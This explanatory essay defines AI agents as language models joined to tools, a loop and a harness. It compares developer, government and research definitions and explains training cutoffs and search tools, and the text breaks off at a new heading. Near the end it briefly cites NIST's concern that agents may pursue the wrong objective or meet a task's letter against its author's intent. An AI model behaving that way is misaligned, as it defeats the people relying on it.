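# What an AI agent is: a language model joined to tools, a loop and an environment

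## What a language model does and what the parts of an agent are

An AI agent is a computer system that pursues an objective by acting. It runs a search, edits a file or fills in a form, reads the result, and continues until it reaches the objective or gives up. In the current sense of the term, the part that picks the actions is a language model, a neural network trained to continue text. Examples include Claude Code and Codex, the programming agents of the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI. Researchers in artificial intelligence were already debating the meaning of "agent" in the 1990s, using thermostats and payroll programs as test cases, and much of what they worked out still applies.

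A language model takes in text and produces probabilities for what comes next. It cannot search or edit anything on its own. Other software has to supply its input, act on its output and return the result to the model.

### Predicting the next token

Language models read and write tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, a model computes

$$p(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1}),$$

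that is, a probability for each token in its vocabulary that this token comes next. After "The meeting room is already", for example, a trained model puts much of the probability on "booked" and "occupied" and almost none on "purple". A small program then picks one token, usually by a random draw weighted by the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. Enough repetitions give a sentence, a page or a piece of code.

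Training sets the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine these probabilities, and using the model afterwards does not change them. The model can therefore draw only on its weights, which reflect nothing later than the end of its training data, and on the text it is given. That text has a maximum length, called the context window, and anything outside the window has no effect on the next token. As a result, according to *The Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Trivedy, 2026), an article from the agent software company LangChain, a model on its own cannot keep a record between interactions, run code, look up current information or set up a computer to work on.

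A chatbot can refer back to earlier messages because a program sends the model the whole conversation each time. As Trivedy describes it, the program runs the model in a loop and adds each new message to the earlier ones. Agents do the same with their actions and results, so the model takes in far more text than it produces. Liu (2026), in *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, a United Nations University report, cites the agent service Manus, whose loops take in roughly 100 tokens for each token they put out. Model providers can store intermediate calculations for the unchanged opening of a text, which by Manus's figures makes those tokens about ten times cheaper. Storing these calculations saves computation, but an earlier message still affects the output only if it is in the context.

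The same model can switch from translation to bookkeeping without retraining when it is given different instructions, examples or documents in its context. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent design, concludes that the quality, order and compression of the supplied text largely determine how the model behaves.

### Agents before language models

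In their 1995 textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig defined an agent as anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors. This is the broadest of the older definitions, and *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) still starts from it.

Also in 1995, Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings proposed a stricter definition. Their agent is a computer system with autonomy (it runs without direct human intervention), reactivity (it responds in good time to changes around it), pro-activeness (it takes the initiative to pursue goals) and social ability (it communicates with other agents or with people).

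Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, reviewed about ten such definitions and then proposed their own. They define an autonomous agent as a system that exists within an environment, senses it and acts on it over time, "in pursuit of its own agenda", and whose actions affect what it senses later.

A thermostat meets the first of these definitions because it has a sensor for the room's temperature, two actions (heating on, heating off) and a rule that connects them. It also meets the third, since turning on the heating changes the temperature it will measure next. Franklin and Graesser accepted such results as a risk of offering any definition. The thermostat meets only part of Wooldridge and Jennings's list. It runs by itself and reacts, but it takes no initiative in any interesting sense and communicates with nobody. In *Intelligent Agents*, a later textbook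 chapter, Wooldridge grants that any control system can count as an agent but keeps the term "intelligent agent" for systems that are reactive, pro-active and social.

Counting the thermostat as an agent does little harm if one follows Russell and Norvig's own advice to treat "agent" as a tool for analysing systems, not as a way of dividing the world into agents and non-agents. The payroll program is a more useful case. It takes input and produces output, so on a loose reading of "sensing" and "acting" it would be an agent, and so would every other program. Franklin and Graesser exclude it because its output does not normally affect what it senses later, and because it runs once and then stays idle until someone runs it again.

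A single call to a language model is not an agent, for the same reasons. The model may write an excellent plan for booking a meeting room, but the plan changes nothing that the model will read, and the computation ends with the last token. Franklin and Graesser's other example, the spell checker, suggests how to fix this. They say that a spell checker run by hand on a finished document is typically not an agent, while one that watches the typing and corrects on the fly might well be. Both do the same task, but they differ in how they connect to their surroundings.

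### The loop

Write $g$ for the objective, $h_t$ for the history after $t$ steps, $a_t$ for the action at step $t$ and $o_{t+1}$ for the observation that comes back. One turn of the agent loop is then

$$a_t \sim p(\,\cdot \mid g, h_t), \qquad h_{t+1} = (h_t,\ a_t,\ o_{t+1}).$$

The model draws an action given the objective and the history. The environment changes, or fails to, and returns an observation. The software around the model adds both to the history, and the next turn begins. Suppose a user wants a meeting room:

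- $g$: a room for six people on Thursday at two o'clock.
- $a_0$: a request for the list of free rooms. $o_1$: Room 3 (four seats), Room 5 (eight seats), Room 7 (twelve seats).
- $a_1$: a request to book Room 5. $o_2$: a refusal, because a colleague took the room a moment ago.
- $a_2$: a request to book Room 7. $o_3$: a confirmation.
- $a_3$: a message telling the user about Room 7. It asks for no further action, so the loop stops.

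The agent needs the loop to handle events like the refusal at $o_2$. Wooldridge models the environment as a function from a state and an action to a *set* of possible next states, because an agent can at best influence its surroundings and the same action can succeed at one moment and fail at the next. A script with "book Room 5" as its second line would have stopped at the refusal or, worse, reported success.

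The model needs the history as well as the latest observation. Wooldridge's general agent is a function from sequences of environment states to actions, $S^* \to A$. The thermostat is a special case that he calls purely reactive, because its action depends only on the present state, $S \to A$. Every purely reactive agent has an equivalent of the general kind, but some general agents have no purely reactive equivalent. In the booking example, a model given only $o_2$ ("already taken") could not tell which room it had tried or which rooms were left. Since the model retains nothing between calls, the history has to go back into the context at every turn.

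None of this changes what the model computes. An action is a string of tokens $y_1, \ldots, y_k$, and its probability is

$$p(a_t \mid g, h_t) = \prod_{i=1}^{k} p(y_i \mid g, h_t, y_1, \ldots, y_{i-1}),$$

which is the next-token formula with the objective and the history as the opening text. "Choosing an action" means writing one more stretch of text, in a format that other software can recognise as a request.

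The formula simplifies what the model receives. On a long task the history outgrows the context window, and even on a short one the model needs other information, such as descriptions of the actions it can take. A program therefore assembles the model's input, a text $C(g, h_t)$. Guo and colleagues write this as an assembly function over instructions, retrieved documents, tool descriptions and results, memory records and the state of the task. If $C$ shortens the history to a summary, the system resembles another of Wooldridge's designs, in which the agent holds an internal state and updates it with each new percept. Wooldridge points out that such an agent can do nothing that an agent with the full history could not. It can easily do less, because the summary may omit facts it needs. If the summary leaves out the number of seats in Room 7, for example, the agent has to look it up again.

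### Model, harness, tools and environment

So far "the software around the model" has covered a lot of ground. Its usual name is the harness, and Guo and colleagues define an agent built on a language model as the pair of the two, $\langle \mathcal{M}, \mathcal{H} \rangle$. The model $\mathcal{M}$ reasons over the text it receives and proposes the next step. The harness $\mathcal{H}$ has six functions:

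- The *observation interface* turns raw signals, such as a web page or a server's reply, into something the model can use.
- The *context manager* decides what enters the context, when, and in what form.
- The *control loop* schedules the steps, retries failed ones and decides when to stop.
- The *action interface* maps the model's output to operations that a computer can execute.
- The *state and artifact store* keeps the conversation, plans, logs and files.
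- *Verification and governance* covers tests, permissions, spending limits and the undoing of mistakes.

The objective is in neither half of the pair. The objective and the environment both condition a particular run, but Guo and colleagues count neither as an internal component of the agent.

This scheme has no separate category for tools, which belong mainly to the action interface. It is convenient to separate them, and Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* does so in its four-part list of model, harness, tools and environment. In its example of a business trip's expenses, the model Claude can read a receipt without tools but cannot file it. A tool here is a function outside the model that runs at the model's request. The environment is whatever the agent observes and changes through tools. The meeting-room task then divides as follows.

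| Piece of the task | Part |
| --- | --- |
| The request for a room for six on Thursday | Objective, from the user |
| The decision to try Room 7 after the refusal, and the text of the request | Model |
| The joining of instructions, tool descriptions and history into one input | Harness: context manager |
| The code that recognises a booking request in the model's output and passes it on | Harness: action interface |
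| The functions "list free rooms" and "book a room" | Tools |
| The company's calendar, including colleagues' bookings | Environment |
| The conversion of the calendar's reply into three short lines of text | Harness: observation interface |
| A rule that the user must approve any room with more than ten seats | Harness: verification and governance |
| The saved record of every request and reply | Harness: state and artifact store |
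| A limit of twenty turns | Harness: control loop |

In this table, the model contributes a decision and some text. The harness accounts for most of the rows, and a gap in any of them causes a different kind of failure. Liu gives several examples. Without a limit on turns, an agent can loop forever, and without permission checks, it can destroy a user's data. If the harness cannot compress the history, the agent loses track of long tasks. A better model would make some of these failures rarer, but the limit, the checks and the compression would still have to be implemented outside the model.

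### Where the lines run

People who build agents do not agree on these borders. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) puts the tools inside the harness, together with the loop, context management and guardrails. The four-part list that Anthropic published the same month makes tools a separate component and limits the harness to instructions and guardrails. It also counts the product in which the agent runs, such as Claude Code, as part of the environment. Liu would call at least some of that the platform, meaning the channel through which a customer gets the agent. Liu also includes the model in a table of eight "harness layers", as the lowest layer. Feng and colleagues specify their example agent by its model, tools, environment and user request, and do not list a harness.

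Trivedy has the simplest rule: "If you're not the model, you're the harness." It is easy to apply because the model's weights are a definite object. Taken literally, though, it would make the company calendar and the colleague who took Room 5 part of the harness. Trivedy's own list is narrower and includes prompts, tools, the file system, the browser and the sandbox (an isolated computer on which an agent can run code safely). Liu instead assigns files, browsers, shells and databases to the environment.

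*Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents*, a 2023 framework paper, uses control to separate an agent from its environment. The public Wikipedia is part of the environment because other users may change it unexpectedly, while an offline copy that only the agent can write to is part of its memory. Similarly, running code on the agent's own virtual machine is a form of internal reasoning, while running it on an outside machine is an external action. The paper also considers how closely parts are coupled. A prompt that proposes answers and another that rates them belong to one agent if each depends on the other's design, but if each is useful alone, it may be better to treat them as two agents.

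Under the test of control, different parts of a file store belong to different categories. A folder of notes that only the agent writes to is memory, while a shared drive that colleagues edit is environment. The function that opens a file is a tool in either case. This seems better than always putting the whole file system in one category, although control comes in degrees, and a project folder that its owner occasionally edits falls somewhere between memory and environment. The 2023 paper lets practitioners choose their own framing in such cases, as long as it is consistent and useful.

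To an engineer, the harness is half of the agent. To the model, it looks more like part of the environment, because everything the harness does reaches the model as tokens, in the same stream as information from the calendar. A refusal might come from the booking server or from a permission rule in the harness, and the model cannot distinguish the two unless the wording reveals the source. In Wooldridge's formalism, a function *see* maps states of the environment to percepts, and two states that give the same percept are indistinguishable to the agent. For a language model, the harness computes a large part of *see*.

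The same ambiguity arose earlier in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards. In *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, Jiang (2019) observed that a pre-processing step can often be treated as part of either the agent or its environment. A value function gives the total reward an agent can expect from a given situation, and Jiang noted that even the optimal value function is not uniquely defined until someone fixes the boundary between agent and environment.

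Similarly, in the meeting room example, suppose the harness cuts long replies to save space, without noting the cut, and passes on only the first line, "Room 3, four seats." The model then tells the user that no suitable room is free. If the agent is just the model, and the harness is part of its environment, this was a reasonable answer to what it observed. But if the agent includes the harness, it had the full list of rooms and got the answer wrong.

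## How developers, researchers and governments define an AI agent

Most people who build agents now use the term to mean, roughly, a language model that chooses its own steps and uses tools in a loop. Governments use the term more loosely and for a wider range of purposes. Researchers who need a firm test, for example to decide which products belong in a catalogue, have mostly written their own.

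### Developers: the model chooses the steps

Anthropic's *Building effective agents* (Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang, December 2024) makes a distinction between workflows and agents that later writers often quote. In a workflow, code written in advance fixes the path through the model calls and tools. Agents are "systems where LLMs dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage" (an LLM is a large language model). Anthropic calls both "agentic systems", so by its definitions a workflow is an agentic system but not an agent.

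The article describes five workflow patterns, two of which are close to being agents. In the "evaluator-optimizer" pattern, one model call writes a text and another criticises it, in a loop. The article still counts this as a workflow, presumably because the feedback comes from a second model call and the code fixes the role of each call. In the "orchestrator-workers" pattern, a central model splits a task into subtasks, hands them to other models and combines the results. One of Anthropic's examples is a coding product that changes many files at once. Only this outline is fixed in advance and the model chooses much of the path, so the pattern could as easily be classed as an agent. Anthropic later describes agents as typically "just LLMs using tools based on environmental feedback in a loop", which is easier to apply.

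Anthropic distinguishes workflows from agents for practical reasons. Workflows are predictable and suit tasks with known steps. Agents are better for open-ended problems where the number of steps can't be predicted, but they cost more and their errors can compound. According to the article, a single well-prepared model call is enough for many applications.

In March 2025, OpenAI's *New tools for building agents* defined agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on behalf of users". OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* uses nearly the same words and adds that the model manages the execution of the task, including recognising when the work is complete, and chooses among its tools according to the state of the work. The guide excludes applications that contain a model but do not let it control the steps, such as "simple chatbots, single-turn LLMs, or sentiment classifiers".

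OpenAI's guide and Anthropic's article use the word "workflow" differently. OpenAI uses it for any sequence of steps that meets a user's goal, such as booking a restaurant, so its agents carry out workflows. Anthropic treats workflows as an alternative to agents. The two companies' definitions of an agent are otherwise close, because both require the model to control the steps.

Another OpenAI document, the developer tutorial *Building agents*, defines an agent as an AI system that has instructions, guardrails and access to tools, and takes action on the user's behalf. This includes a system that is connected to other systems and acts on the user's input, but not a chatbot that answers questions. The definition does not require the model to choose the order of the steps. A third OpenAI definition, in *A business leader’s guide to working with agents*, is a system that can "plan, decide, and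 act independently to achieve a goal".

The programmer Simon Willison gave the shortest definition in wide use in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition* (2025): "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." The goal implies a stopping condition for the loop. Willison saw no need to mention memory, because earlier tool calls stay in the conversation and serve as short-term memory, and long-term memory can be added as another tool.

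Willison also considered adding that a user sets the goal, but decided against it because one model can set a goal for another, as happens in Claude Code. OpenAI's phrase "on your behalf" is closer to the legal sense of "agent", a person who acts for someone else. *Governing AI Agents* (2025), a legal study, cites the judge Lord Herschell's 1897 remark that no word is "more commonly and constantly abused" than "agent".

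### Governments: one term, two terms or none

In January 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) invited comments on the security of agents. Its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) describes an agent system as at least one generative model plus "scaffolding software", its name for the harness, which gives the model "tools to take a range of discretionary actions". NIST limited the request to systems that can make persistent changes outside themselves. It excluded chatbots and systems that look up documents for a model, unless someone has set them up to act autonomously. These limits set the scope of a consultation, so they are weaker evidence of what NIST means by "agent" than the description is.

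NIST treats "AI agents" and "agentic AI" as synonyms. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, distinguishes them. Its working paper *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations* (February 2026) collected the features that existing definitions mention most often. *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, the authors' summary of that paper, describes an AI agent as perceiving and acting on its environment with a degree of autonomy, using tools as needed for specific goals and adapting to changing inputs. Agentic AI generally means "systems composed of multiple co-ordinated AI agents", which divide up complex objectives and work on them for longer with little supervision. The French research institute Inria (2026) cites the OECD and also counts collaboration between several agents among the main characteristics of agentic AI.

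The French competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, uses the word "agent" most broadly. Its *Opinion 26-A-05 of July 17, 2026* says that generative AI tools began as conversational agents and evolved into AI agents that can plan and coordinate tasks. Its examples of agents' tasks include writing emails and editing images. It also says that some agents "are no longer limited to simple question-and-answer interfaces", which implies that others still are. The authority puts the combined share of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic at more than 84% of the global market in May 2026. A narrower definition would describe a different market, perhaps with different shares. But the broad definition makes sense for a competition inquiry because the same companies sell both the chat product and the agent, and ChatGPT users can switch between the two.

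The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has no separate term for AI agents. *Mind the Gap* (Osmond and Jego, 2026), a survey of legal and policy definitions, explains that an agent falls under the Act's general definition of an AI system. The Act defines this as a machine-based system that operates with "varying levels of autonomy" and infers from its input how to generate outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments. It attaches duties to the system's intended purpose and divides them between the "provider" who develops the system and the "deployer" who uses it.

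### A catalogue with an entry test

Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, documented 30 agent products and needed a rule for choosing them. They declined to propose another definition and combined elements of earlier ones into four criteria, all of which a product had to meet:

- *Autonomy*: the system can do most of a task independently, though it may still rely on the user for critical decisions.
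- *Goal complexity*: it can take a high-level objective and reliably make at least three tool calls without step-by-step instructions.
- *Environmental interaction*: it can choose tools and has write access to a computer, so it can change things as well as read them.
- *Generality*: it can handle under-specified instructions and adapt to new tasks.

Further rules covered a product's importance and availability, and required that it be usable for general purposes. Of 95 candidates, 30 passed.

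### Five test cases

The definitions are easier to compare when applied to specific systems. The first is the thermostat from the 1990s debates. The plain chatbot answers from its weights and the conversation. The search chatbot can also make one web search before it answers, using a query the model writes. In the fixed pipeline, code has a model classify each customer email, has a model draft a reply and then sends the reply, always in that order. The coding agent reads files, edits them and runs tests until the tests pass or it gives up.

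| Definition | Thermostat | Plain chatbot | Chatbot with one search | Fixed pipeline | Coding agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | No | No | No, an "augmented LLM" | No, a workflow | Yes |
| OpenAI, practical guide | No | No | Arguable | No | Yes |
| OpenAI, tutorial | No | No | Arguable | Yes | Yes |
| Willison | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| NIST | No | No | Probably not | Probably not | Yes |
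| OECD, "AI agent" | Probably not | Probably not | Arguable | Arguable | Yes |
| OECD, "agentic AI" | No | No | No | No | Only with several coordinated agents |
| Autorité de la concurrence | No | Yes | Yes | Arguable | Yes |
| EU AI Act, "AI system" | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Staufer and colleagues | No | No | No | No | Yes, if usable for general tasks |

Almost all of the new definitions exclude thermostats, which were a problem for the older definitions. Most do so by naming a language model or a generative model as a component. The OECD's definition of "AI agent" does not, and a thermostat comes close to meeting its wording. But that definition builds on the OECD's definition of an AI system, which requires inference, and a thermostat that follows a fixed temperature rule does not infer anything.

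The search chatbot is harder to classify. OpenAI's guide excludes single-turn models, yet its first code example is a "weather agent" with one tool, a weather lookup. OpenAI's software lets the model call that tool again, whereas the search chatbot has to answer after one search, however bad the results. If it were allowed two searches, the model could use the first results to write the second query. That is the smallest system in which the loop has any effect, and it meets Willison's definition. By comparison, the Index's minimum of three calls is a conventional cutoff.

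A chatbot that only reads would not qualify for the Index, however many searches it ran. Staufer and colleagues exclude the web search features of ChatGPT and Claude, which they say mainly retrieve and summarise. Willison and Anthropic do not require write access, so under their definitions a program that searches and reads for an hour to answer a hard question is an agent.

The pipeline raises the opposite problem, because it has real effects but the model doesn't choose the steps. Each email it sends is a lasting change outside the system, so it meets the definition in OpenAI's tutorial. Anthropic, Willison and OpenAI's guide exclude it because the model never decides what happens next. Both approaches are useful. A wrong refund notice matters just as much to the customer whether a model or a programmer chose the order of the steps. The difference matters for testing, because a fixed pipeline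 has few paths and a tester can check each one. Commercial products often mix the two designs. Thirteen of the Index's 30 entries are business platforms that Staufer and colleagues describe as typically "workflow builders with agentic actions within nodes", meaning fixed outlines with some freedom inside each step.

All the definitions cover a coding agent except the OECD's definition of "agentic AI", which may cover it for only part of a task. Claude Code can start sub-agents, so it might count as an AI agent while it fixes a typo and as agentic AI while it reorganises a whole program. Osmond and Jego call this use of "agentic" a categorical error. They argue that a single model in a loop with write access to a live database can do a great deal of damage, while several models that only exchange messages may do very little. Their point about risk is convincing, but the OECD can reply that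 it was reporting how the literature uses the words, and that coordination brings problems of its own. NIST uses the terms interchangeably but still asks separately about threats specific to multi-agent systems.

### Is autonomy a matter of degree?

Feng and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement, and divide it into five levels by the user's role. They illustrate all five levels with the same agent, using the same model, tools and computer, and the same request to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

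1. *Operator*. The user plans and does the research. The agent suggests search queries, summarises reports when told to and completes lines of code.
2. *Collaborator*. The agent drafts a plan, which the user edits. They divide the tasks, and the user can take over the agent's work at any time.
3. *Consultant*. The agent leads the work and consults the user about sources and direction. The user can comment and request changes but cannot take over.
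4. *Approver*. The agent contacts the user only when it is stuck, needs a password or wants approval for a consequential action.
5. *Observer*. The user can read a log and press an emergency off-switch.

Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision, separate from capability. A developer can build a very capable agent that checks with its user before every action, or let a weak one run unattended on simple tasks. They also separate autonomy from agency, the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. An agent that runs all day in the background with only a calculator has more autonomy but less agency than one that has many tools and keeps checking with its user.

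Osmond and Jego call such thinking the "levels of autonomy" fallacy. They criticize official texts such as the AI Act and do not discuss Feng and colleagues. In their view, autonomy is a structural change from running the model once to running it in an agent loop. They say a state-of-the-art model that only writes text has "zero agency", while a smaller, older model in a loop with write access to a database is highly agentic. They argue that placing chatbots and agents on one scale, with human presence as the only variable, hides the engineering decision that separates them.

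They are right that a system with a loop differs in kind from one without. Leaving a chatbot unsupervised does not make it a coding agent. The problem is clear at the lowest of the five levels, where a tool that completes a line of code on request may need no loop and would not count as an agent under most of the definitions above. Staufer and colleagues use the same scale but include only products at level 2 or higher.

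However, systems that have the loop can still differ in autonomy, as Osmond and Jego's own account implies. They describe autonomy as the absence of a human confirmation step between the model's output and the execution of a tool call. A harness can require that step for every call, for none, or only for some, such as deleting files and sending money. The same loop with the same tools can therefore run with more or less autonomy, which is what Feng and colleagues set out to describe. Osmond and Jego also warn that regulators may create a safe harbour for "Level 3" agents, a warning that makes sense only if levels of autonomy are meaningful. The two positions are compatible if the loop determines whether a system is an agent and the user's role determines how autonomous it is.

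Measuring an agent's level of autonomy is harder than defining it. Feng and colleagues propose running the agent on a set of tasks without help, then adding user involvement round by round until its score reaches a threshold. The round in which it succeeds gives the level. But the result also depends on the agent's capability, which their definition of autonomy excludes. A weak agent that never consults anyone could fail every round, although it is fully autonomous by their definition.

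### Testing the survey of legal definitions

Osmond and Jego examined eleven texts and found four recurring errors: treating autonomy as a scale, equating "agentic" with "multi-agent", using human terms such as "reason" and "decide", and claiming that agents learn and remember. They conclude that regulators focus on the model's apparent judgement when they should look at the instructions, permissions and isolation that developers control.

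Osmond and Jego's choice of texts weakens their claim of a general failure by regulators. Two of the eleven texts, a working paper by two researchers and a press release from the Bank of Singapore, are not official. They use the 2020 edition of Singapore's official framework and a general NIST framework from January 2023, both older than most of the agents in question. NIST's notice of January 2026, published almost three months before the date on their paper, describes an agent as a model plus software that equips it with tools, which is very close to the architectural description they find missing.

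Osmond and Jego object to human vocabulary on the grounds that a language model does not reason, because it only performs "probabilistic token prediction". That phrase fairly describes what a model outputs, but it leaves open what the computation behind the output achieves. A chess program compares moves even though it only does arithmetic. OpenAI's tutorial describes models that write out a chain of thought before the final answer, in which they form, test and refine hypotheses, and reports that this makes answers to difficult questions more reliable. Denying that this is reasoning requires an account of what reasoning is, which Osmond and Jego do not give. They also write that the model predicts tokens "to minimise a loss function", but this describes training, not what a deployed model does when it runs.

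They criticise the government of New South Wales for writing that agents perceive and plan, but their own proposed definition of agentic AI includes "perceiving context, planning, and executing multi-step actions". Staufer and colleagues explain in a footnote that words like "choose" are shorthand for computational processes and imply no human-like intention, which is probably enough for a definition.

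Osmond and Jego are right that the model's weights stay fixed and that an agent's "memory" is stored text. But they go too far when they conclude that the system "has not changed at all", because they also argue that an agent is the whole system, not just the model. If the agent saves a note about a failed approach and avoids that approach the next day, the system's behavior has changed.

Their practical advice mostly survives these objections, because someone can inspect tool permissions and access controls whether or not models reason. They also give a good example of a gap in the AI Act. A company that takes a freely available model, puts it in a loop and gives it access to a live customer database is a "deployer", even though it has made the decisions that turn the model into an agent. But permissions are not enough. Osmond and Jego write that an agent is "strictly bound" by its instructions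 and tools, while elsewhere they more plausibly dismiss written instructions as a safeguard because a model may not follow them. NIST's list of risks includes models that nobody has tampered with but that pursue the wrong objective, or meet the letter of a task in a way its author did not intend. An agent can do this with tools it is permitted to use, so regulators have reason to care about the model's behaviour as well as the harness.

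### Can the word be rescued?

Bent (2025), in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, argues that researchers can no longer compare work on agents because the word covers too much. Bent gives the example of two papers from the same conference. In one, the agents are language models that make medical decisions together, and in the other they are programs that learn to play hide and seek through reinforcement learning.

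Bent proposes that an agent must have a measurable and lasting effect on its environment, pursue goals through multi-step planning, and keep a representation of its environment that persists between interactions. Bent then rates systems that meet all three requirements as threshold, intermediate or advanced on each of five dimensions: environmental interaction, goal-directed behaviour, temporal coherence (consistent operation over time), learning and autonomy. Simple chatbots don't meet the requirements, but a robot vacuum cleaner does, and it rates as intermediate for autonomy and for the map it keeps of the home. Models with tools are an edge case, and whether they qualify depends on the implementation.

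The proposal covers robots and game-playing programs, which definitions built around language models leave out. However, its requirements are less firm than they look. Bent excludes static expert systems (programs that apply hand-written rules) partly because they cannot learn, but learning is not one of the three requirements, and the vacuum cleaner cannot learn either. A model with tools must also show goal-directed behaviour "beyond simple pattern matching", and careful readers could easily disagree about whether it does.

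Bent acknowledges that the framework needs quantitative measures, and Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, collect candidates. One is the Tool Dexterity Index:

$$\text{TDI} = \frac{\text{sum of tool use scores}}{\text{opportunities to use tools}}$$

Using a tool optimally scores $+1$, misusing one scores $-1$ and neglecting a better tool scores $-0.5$. An agent with four opportunities that uses tools optimally three times and misuses one once scores $(3-1)/4 = 0.5$. This is a reasonable measure of skill, but it cannot be used to determine whether a system is an agent, because an agent can use tools badly.

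Willison was at first as exasperated as Bent. In *Building effective agents*, a December 2024 note on Anthropic's article, Willison complained that most people who say "agent" assume everyone else shares their definition. Willison had also collected 211 definitions on Twitter, which Google's Gemini model sorted into 13 groups. By September 2025, Willison thought that people who build with language models had settled on tools in a loop as the definition, and that the word had become useful among them. Willison based this on a few weeks of conversations in which nobody needed a definition, but conceded that people outside that group still use "agent" for a replacement for human staff, or for almost anything "autonomous".

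A year later, Lassiter and Bent still found no widely accepted definition, and pointed to the different wordings of OpenAI and Anthropic. But Anthropic's article and OpenAI's practical guide disagree on only one of the five test cases, the search chatbot, so their definitions are closer than the wording suggests. Lassiter and Bent also cite a 2026 textbook that includes network optimisation in its description of agents, which is better evidence of disagreement. In a study by Shome and colleagues, which they cite too, users hesitated to send an agent instructions because they could not tell how far it would go. A shared definition might help such users a little, but whether a particular agent will stop before it spends their money depends on its tools and on where its harness requires approval.

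Willison's claim and Bent's complaint both seem right, but about different groups. Programmers can now say "agent" to each other and expect to be understood, while a robotics researcher and a competition lawyer cannot. For them, Bent's more modest recommendation that authors state which properties they mean, and to what degree, is more useful than any single definition.

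## A question about this week's news: why a text predictor needs a search tool

Developers generally define an agent as having tools, and a question about recent news is perhaps the simplest way to see why. Suppose a city held an election for mayor last Tuesday, and Dunn, the mayor for eight years, lost to a challenger named Petrie. A week later someone asks a language model, "Who won last week's election for mayor?" The model has no tools, and its training ended months before the vote.

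The model will continue the text in whatever way its training makes likely. It may answer "Dunn", since years of local news in the training data connect that name with the office. It may guess from older facts about the candidates, and some guesses turn out right. Or it may reply that it has no information about recent events. The model produces this reply by prediction too, without consulting a list of what it knows. Developers train models on examples of such replies, which makes them more probable after questions of this kind.

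With a search tool, the same model can write a query. The harness runs the search and puts into the context window a local newspaper's report that Petrie beat Dunn. If $q$ is the question, $d$ the retrieved text and $y$ the answer, the model now computes $p(y \mid q, d)$ instead of $p(y \mid q)$. The weights are the same, and the model still predicts one token after another. "Petrie" is now the likely answer because text that follows a report of Petrie's victory usually agrees with it, but the calculation includes no check that the report is true.

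US forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January 2026. WIRED asked several chatbots about it that morning and reported their answers in *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro. ChatGPT Disagrees*. ChatGPT answered, "That didn't happen." Claude also began by writing that no such thing had happened as of its knowledge cutoff in January 2025. It then wrote, "Let me search for current information about Venezuela and Maduro", ran the search and summarised the morning's events. The search gave Claude news reports to work from, in addition to the question and its weights.

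### The training cutoff

A model's training cutoff is the date its training data ends. The cutoff is already months in the past when the model is released, and the gap grows for as long as people use it. Anthropic's specifications page, *Claude Fable 5*, lists a cutoff of January 2026, a release date of 9 June 2026 and a commitment not to retire the model before June 2027. By then, the model's newest training data will be seventeen months old. The ChatGPT model that denied Maduro's capture had a cutoff of September 2024.

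The stated date can also be too generous. Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, distinguish it from the effective cutoff, the date of the version of a source that a model matches best. To find it, they collected monthly versions of about 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles, from April 2016 to April 2023, and measured how well different models predicted each version. Their measure was perplexity,

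$$\mathrm{PPL}(x) = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\ldots,x_{t-1})\Big),$$

which is low when a model gives high probability to the tokens that actually come next. The month with the lowest average perplexity is the effective cutoff for Wikipedia.

As expected, models trained on the Pile, an open dataset that contains a March 2020 copy of Wikipedia, best matched the versions of articles from that month. But RedPajama, an open model, best matched versions from mid-2019, even though its training data included a copy from March 2023.

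Cheng and colleagues found two causes in the training data. First, developers take much of their text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and each new edition contains a lot of old text. The 2023 material includes versions of Wikipedia articles going back to 2016. Second, the software developers use to remove duplicates misses copies that differ slightly, so the data can contain many old versions of an article, while the newest typically appears once. More than 80% of the Wikipedia documents in RedPajama's data came from before 2023. The Pile didn't have this problem, partly because its makers deliberately included their Wikipedia copy three times. Cheng and colleagues found that a model trained on a deduplicated version of the Pile had an earlier effective cutoff.

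These are small models by current standards, and the leading companies do not publish the data needed to check theirs the same way. Perplexity measures the fit to a whole article, so a model could match the 2019 text best and still have learned the result of a 2022 election. But people keep writing about an event for years, so the last months before any cutoff are probably thinly covered. Anthropic seems to allow for this. According to WIRED, Claude Sonnet 4.5's training data ran to July 2025, but Anthropic called the model's knowledge reliable only up to January 2025. If Petrie had won two months before a model's cutoff, the training data would include eight years of text about Dunn as mayor but only a few weeks of text about Petrie as mayor.

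The words "last week" in the question cause a further difficulty, because a model has no clock and produces the same probabilities for the same input whenever it runs. Unless the harness writes the date into the context, the model can only infer it, and its training data all come from before the cutoff. It may then treat last week's vote as a future event, or take "last week's election" to mean the one four years earlier. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested chatbots on fresh news using questions that included the date ("Today is February 10, 2026"). A date does not supply the missing result, but it can show that the question concerns a time after the cutoff, which should make the model more likely to request a search.

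### Why frequent retraining is a poor substitute

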